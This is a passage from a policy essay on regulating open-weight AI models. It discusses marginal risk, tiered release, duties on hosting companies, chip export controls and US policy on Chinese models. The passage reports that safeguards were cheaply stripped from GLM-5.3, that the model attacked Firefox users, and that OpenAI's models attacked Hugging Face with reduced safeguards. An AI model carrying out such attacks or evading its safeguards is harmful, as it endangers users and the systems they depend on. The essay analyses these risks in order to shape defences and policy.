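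On the sixth indicator, organised groups can afford to use the exempt models privately, but most individuals can't yet. The government therefore still has some influence through cloud companies and model hosts, but the framework doesn't use it. Axios reports that the text disclaims any restriction on open models after their release.

The framework's premise is correct in that the very strongest models are closed and belong to a few American companies that the government can influence. But the exemption is based on the assumption that open-weight models aren't dangerous enough to need a review, which is no longer true for cyberattacks. Nobody can say whether it is true for biology, and the classified test wouldn't answer that question because the order limits it to cyber abilities.

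The government could easily check the cyber part of that assumption. It can download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro without anyone's permission and run the NSA's test on them. If either passes the threshold for a covered model, the exemption leaves out a model that officials would have reviewed had it been closed.

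## What can rules still achieve once capable weights are public?

If GLM-5.3 scored above the government's threshold on the NSA's test, officials couldn't recall it. They could still decide how strictly to treat models that remain closed, what to require of companies that host or run published ones, and how to protect likely victims. People who agree that a release is irreversible disagree about which of these measures are worth taking.

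### What a release adds

Much of the disagreement about the risk of published models comes from comparing them with different things. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a common method for assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An analyst names a threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, judges how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain. When they applied this method to studies of misuse, they found the research insufficient to say how much risk open models added.

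By late 2026 there was enough evidence to assess the added risk from public weights for one threat, attacks on Firefox users who haven't yet installed a security fix. Skilled people and Mythos Preview could already build such attacks, but few people have the skill, and Anthropic chose who could use that model. The main defence is automatic updating. Epoch AI's successful attacks with GLM-5.3 are evidence of added risk. Mozilla could defend its users by getting fixes to them sooner. It is still uncertain whether criminals can repeat what a well-funded testing team did.

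On this evidence, publishing GLM-5.3 added a substantial risk. A second open-weight model with the same ability would add much less, because attackers already have the first. The estimate of added risk therefore depends on the baseline. Supporters of strict rules on closed models usually compare a release with a situation where only monitored services offer the capability, while their critics assume that a similar Chinese model is already freely available. Advocates of openness also subtract the harm that defenders prevent by using the published model.

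### Time for defenders

Rules on closed models can be worth having even if every capability eventually spreads. While only closed models have a new ability, developers can offer it to defenders first and watch for abuse. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, and Uren mentions a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. In July 2026 the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, probably found with AI, though nobody had confirmed it.

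A delay before open-weight models catch up helps defenders only if they can find, fix and patch flaws before it ends. Suppose an open-weight model catches up after 120 days and a hospital takes 90 days to install an update. Security teams then have 30 days to find a flaw and write the fix. If the hospital takes six months, it will be exposed no matter how quickly the security teams work. Disclosing many flaws at once can hurt organizations that are slow to install updates, because attackers can study each fix to locate the flaw.

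Closed developers renew their lead as long as they keep advancing, so the argument still holds after one capability becomes public. But it supports some rules much better than others. Rules that secure weights or give vetted defenders early access make good use of the lag. An order that switches a model off for everyone, as in June, uses up the same time without helping anyone prepare.

### Restrictions that send users elsewhere

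Critics of these rules argue that they mostly inconvenience the companies that obey them. After the US government cut off Fable 5, competitors advertised their independence from American policy. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to an article in Lawfare. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to seek sovereignty through open weights. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the government's reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may partly explain the reversal, but the government also got new safeguards and promises from Anthropic first.

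If rules stopped American developers from publishing open-weight models, many of their users would probably download Chinese ones instead. Just Security points out that Chinese open-weight models are spreading in ways far harder to contain than physical supply chains.

This argument is more persuasive about market share than about danger. A company that moves its invoice processing from Claude to Qwen hasn't made anyone less safe. Safety depends on whether an attacker who can't use the best closed model can find a good substitute. In July, a joint British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below other frontier models in cybersecurity, Axios reported. An attacker who had to use it instead of Mythos 5 would therefore have been worse off. The critics have a better case when it comes to the abilities that GLM-5.3 acquired a month later.

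*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) suggests mandatory safety testing for every model, regardless of where it was made. This would be fairer than testing only American models. The requirement alone would not stop a foreign company from publishing an untested model, so a government would need some power over the companies that distribute or run it.

### Openness as a defence

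The best recent example of open weights helping a defender comes from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with leading closed models, but this meant submitting many real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked, according to The Stack. The company complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Fortune, 2026).

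Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so none of the sensitive data left its systems. AI agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. SC Media quotes it advising other defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident".

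This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, though it is one case, and the claim about time saved comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. A closed-model developer could meet part of the need by approving incident responders in advance, but the responders would still have to send the developer their data. The case doesn't show that the most capable models should be public, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being about four months behind the closed frontier on short cyber tasks.

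Industry made a broader case that month in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the signatories want the United States to develop strong open models of its own, and warn that "premature restrictions" could weaken competition or push innovation abroad. They also argue that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe, because those models can be breached or misused. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, since the attacking models were closed and their developer had reduced their safeguards.

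Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the letter had 25 signatories on 24 July and 235 by 2 August, including Amazon and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Several of them also profit from free models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face hosts them. Commercial interest explains OpenAI's signature less well, because OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models.

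Tse and colleagues agree that open weights can strengthen defence, but say they lower overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than models improve and reach attackers. That seems the right test, and the result differs by field. Defenders can use a published model to find and repair software flaws, but it is much less clear how they would use one to stop a new biological virus.

### Designs that do not need the developer's control

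Several kinds of rule could still work after a release, or just before one, without any power to monitor or withdraw the model.

| Design | Who must act | What it cannot stop | If the publisher is abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' own framework for open weights | Developers, then hosts | Publication by a developer that ignores it | Works if the publisher adopts it |
| Release by tiers of tested capability | Independent testers and a regulator | New uses of a model that testers judged safe | Fails unless domestic hosts enforce it |
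| Tests and notice before publication | Developers | Misuse after the notice period ends | Fails unless domestic hosts enforce it |
| Duties on hosts and cloud companies | Hosting sites, model services, chip rental companies | Use on private or foreign machines | Works for customers of domestic companies |
| Export controls on computing power | Governments, chip sellers, data centres | Use of models already public | Works, but only against future models |
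| Protection of likely targets | Software makers, hospitals, DNA suppliers | Attacks that nobody prepared for | Works equally well |

### Replacing control stage by stage

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework for open weights is the most systematic attempt at such a design. Tse and colleagues propose substitutes for measures that rely on the developer keeping control.

| Measure that needs control | Substitute | Main weakness |
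| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking customers' identities | Sites that distribute the model and companies that run it check their users | Users with private copies avoid both |
| Filtering requests and answers | Developers remove hazardous material from the training data | Users can supply the missing information |
| Testing the model with its safeguards on | Developers fine-tune and edit the model as an attacker would, and auditors get full access to the weights | Attackers may find better methods later |
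| Monitoring use | Developers watch for abuse of similar closed services and for altered copies on public sites, and share warnings | Most private use stays invisible |
| Withdrawing a release | Developers release in stages, starting with vetted users | The last stage is permanent |

The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a model in the green zone if the risk stays acceptable even if someone removes its safeguards. For a model in the yellow zone, the developer should limit access, for example to approved researchers, or offer the model through a service while it decides whether to release the weights. The developer should suspend releasing a model in the red zone.

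How much testing a model needs depends partly on marginal risk. A release that goes beyond the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks. Scaling the tests this way avoids burdening small developers, but it could let a series of small steps add up to a dangerous one, so the framework calls for developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

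The zones also depend on how well society can absorb the harm. A model might be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable after hospitals have improved their security. However, a developer can't publish weights only in well-prepared countries, so the preparation that matters is that of the least prepared place where an attack would do serious damage. The framework doesn't really address this problem.

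Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, other users then got access through a service, and Z.AI published the weights last. But the Z.AI statement they cite for this plan is dated 14 August, four days before the weights came out, so defenders outside the partner group may have had very little time. The framework doesn't assign the model to a zone. Given how cheaply Anthropic removed the model's refusals and what the model did to Firefox, it is hard to see how the green zone could have been right.

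The framework is voluntary, and one of its two publishers is a company whose releases it would govern. But it has an advantage over any American bill because a leading Chinese developer helped write it. If other Chinese companies adopted it, it could influence releases that regulators in Washington and Brussels have little power to stop.

### Deciding access by tested capability

Under a tiered system, how freely people can get a model depends on what testing shows it can do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should publish weights only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. It notes that without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

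*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers of access. Anyone could download models meant for learning, but developers would deliberately limit what these models can do. Models for research and business would require registration as their abilities increased, and some could still have open weights. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through services that record their use. Regulators or independent testing bodies would assign the tiers, because developers would have an incentive to choose a low one.

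They would look at a model's capability, autonomy, field, intended use and safety record, and apply the highest tier that any of these indicates. Autonomy runs from 0, for a model that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. GLM-5.3 would probably rate at least 2, because it worked through long attacks with little supervision. Regardless of that rating, its results in cyber tests would probably put it in the top tier, and people could then use it only through a supervised service.

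Such a system would have made GLM-5.3 much harder to misuse if China had enforced it. It would also hinder defenders. If testers had put GLM-5.2 in a tier that required registration, Hugging Face would have had to register beforehand or within hours to use the model in July.

A less restrictive rule would leave the final decision to the developer but require tests and a notice period before it publishes the weights. A law could also require the developer to give software companies the model some weeks in advance so they could look for flaws. The regulator would need a deadline for its review, or the notice period could become an indefinite ban.

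In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a free speech problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing scheme anyway. Courts have long distrusted laws that require permission before speaking, and have demanded narrow criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. A vague power to block dangerous models might not survive a First Amendment challenge.

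### Hosting sites, model services and clouds

Most people who use a large published model depend on a company to provide it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should pay more attention to firms that provide access to models, and should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims. *Responsibility follows control*, on the site dri.es, draws a comparison with drink-driving, where each rule applies to whoever controls that part of the danger. Carmakers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and bars can lose theirs or be sued for serving someone who is visibly drunk.

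Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope distribute model weights. A law could require such sites to test popular models, record who downloads the most dangerous ones and remove copies with their safeguards stripped out. A site can automatically recognise an identical file, but not one in which even a single weight has changed. Tse and colleagues describe methods that trace a modified model back to its original, though a determined person can defeat them. A site in another country may also keep offering models that an American site removes.

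Companies that run models for customers can do more because they can see the requests. But they can't always tell what a request is for. When Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, none of the companies hosting the model objected. Under a stricter duty to block suspicious requests, hosts would probably also block people like Hugging Face's investigators, so the rule would have to include a quick way for defenders to prove who they are.

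Cloud companies that rent out chips see the least of what users do with a model. Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 chip-hours, or 64 chips for a day and a half, and many ordinary customers rent that much. Requiring cloud companies to report every job of that size would produce many useless reports, but requiring them to verify customers' identities and keep the records could help investigators after an attack.

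These duties apply to domestic companies even when the model's publisher is Chinese, which makes them more useful than most rules on developers. They can't prevent private use, because a criminal group with enough chips can run the model itself, as Hugging Face did.

### Where export controls still work

Export law can't reach weights that anyone can download, but Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that a developer or user can't easily avoid and that the government can reach. The most obvious one is probably getting the computing power needed to train the next model.

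In November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Chinese developers had been using such chips in data centres outside China. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

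A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. If Moonshot were the only publisher and always returned to within 64 days, the average lag would be

64 days + half the interval between releases.

That is about 155 days if releases are six months apart and about 247 if they are a year apart, so the longer gap would give defenders three more months on average. The real gain would be smaller if Z.AI, DeepSeek or an American company published a good model in the meantime, and larger if the shortage of chips also made Moonshot's models worse.

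Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that developers will find a way around any single point of control. It cites more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market in chips, and recommends several layers of control instead. Even perfect chip controls would not reduce the danger from GLM-5.3, which is already dangerous without further training.

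The Chinese government can act more directly, by refusing to let a Chinese company publish its model weights. Uren doubts that the government will stay comfortable with Chinese companies giving away powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. If he is right, the export controls Beijing proposed in October could slow the spread of capable weights more than any American law. Beijing could also use them simply to protect Chinese companies' commercial advantage.

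### Protecting the targets

Measures that protect likely victims work regardless of who published the model or whether the attacker downloaded it, stole it or used a closed one. They are the only measures here that still help after a secret theft.

For software, the aim is to shorten the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took 12 hours. If Mozilla got an update to most users within 12 hours of publishing its code, or kept the code private until most users had the update, such an attack would usually come too late. Keeping code private even briefly is awkward for a project developed in the open, but it may be worthwhile for security fixes. Hospitals and power companies have a harder task, because an update can break equipment that has to keep running.

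In biology, Tse and colleagues suggest requiring companies that make custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Someone who can get instructions for building a virus from a model still has to obtain the material. Checks would do less against a state laboratory or anyone else who can make DNA without a supplier.

The main objection is that a developer that publishes a model pays nothing to protect a hospital from it, and the hospital has no say in the decision to publish. Money from governments or a levy on AI companies could correct this, though a levy would not reach foreign publishers. Such protection is also slow to build, so the work has to begin before the dangerous weights are public.

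### Why Washington has not banned Chinese models

In 2025 the Trump administration considered four ways of discouraging Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The first three were putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, issuing an official security warning, and using the administration's powers over supply chains. The fourth was allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four.

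The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived talk of restrictions. The model was cheap and nearly as good as the leading American ones, and the government said it was partly a product of distillation. Worries about cyberattacks had grown, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and key opponent of restrictions, had left. As of 21 July, the White House had still not ruled out action on Chinese open-source models, Semafor reported.

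The government held back partly because of its relationship with Beijing. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration waited to avoid friction, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Another reason was demand from American companies, which had few good domestic alternatives. David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. In August, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

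A ban would also be very hard to enforce, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, because anyone can download the weights and run them privately. Putting a developer on the Entity List does not seem to stop Americans from using its models either, although Axios describes a designation as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. Z.AI had been on the list for eighteen months when Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in it had suffered.

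In September the government was still considering Entity List designations and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Zhou reports that by mid-October it had done neither, and that Sacks had suggested AI companies' own defences against distillation could make intervention less urgent. The November chip rules were a further step against Chinese developers, but the government appears not to have banned their models by early December.

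Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Zhou expects that rules like this could also discourage companies that sell to the government from using Chinese models elsewhere in their business.

The commercial argument against a wider ban has weakened since July, because American companies can now choose Muse Spark Open, Ergo or Beam, a coding model from the start-up Reflection AI. But a ban would still do little about marginal risk, because it would mainly affect law-abiding American users while attackers at home and abroad kept their copies. The purchasing rules address a different danger, that a Chinese model contains a hidden flaw or leaves the government dependent on a foreign supplier. The government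 can enforce these rules because it controls its own contracts.
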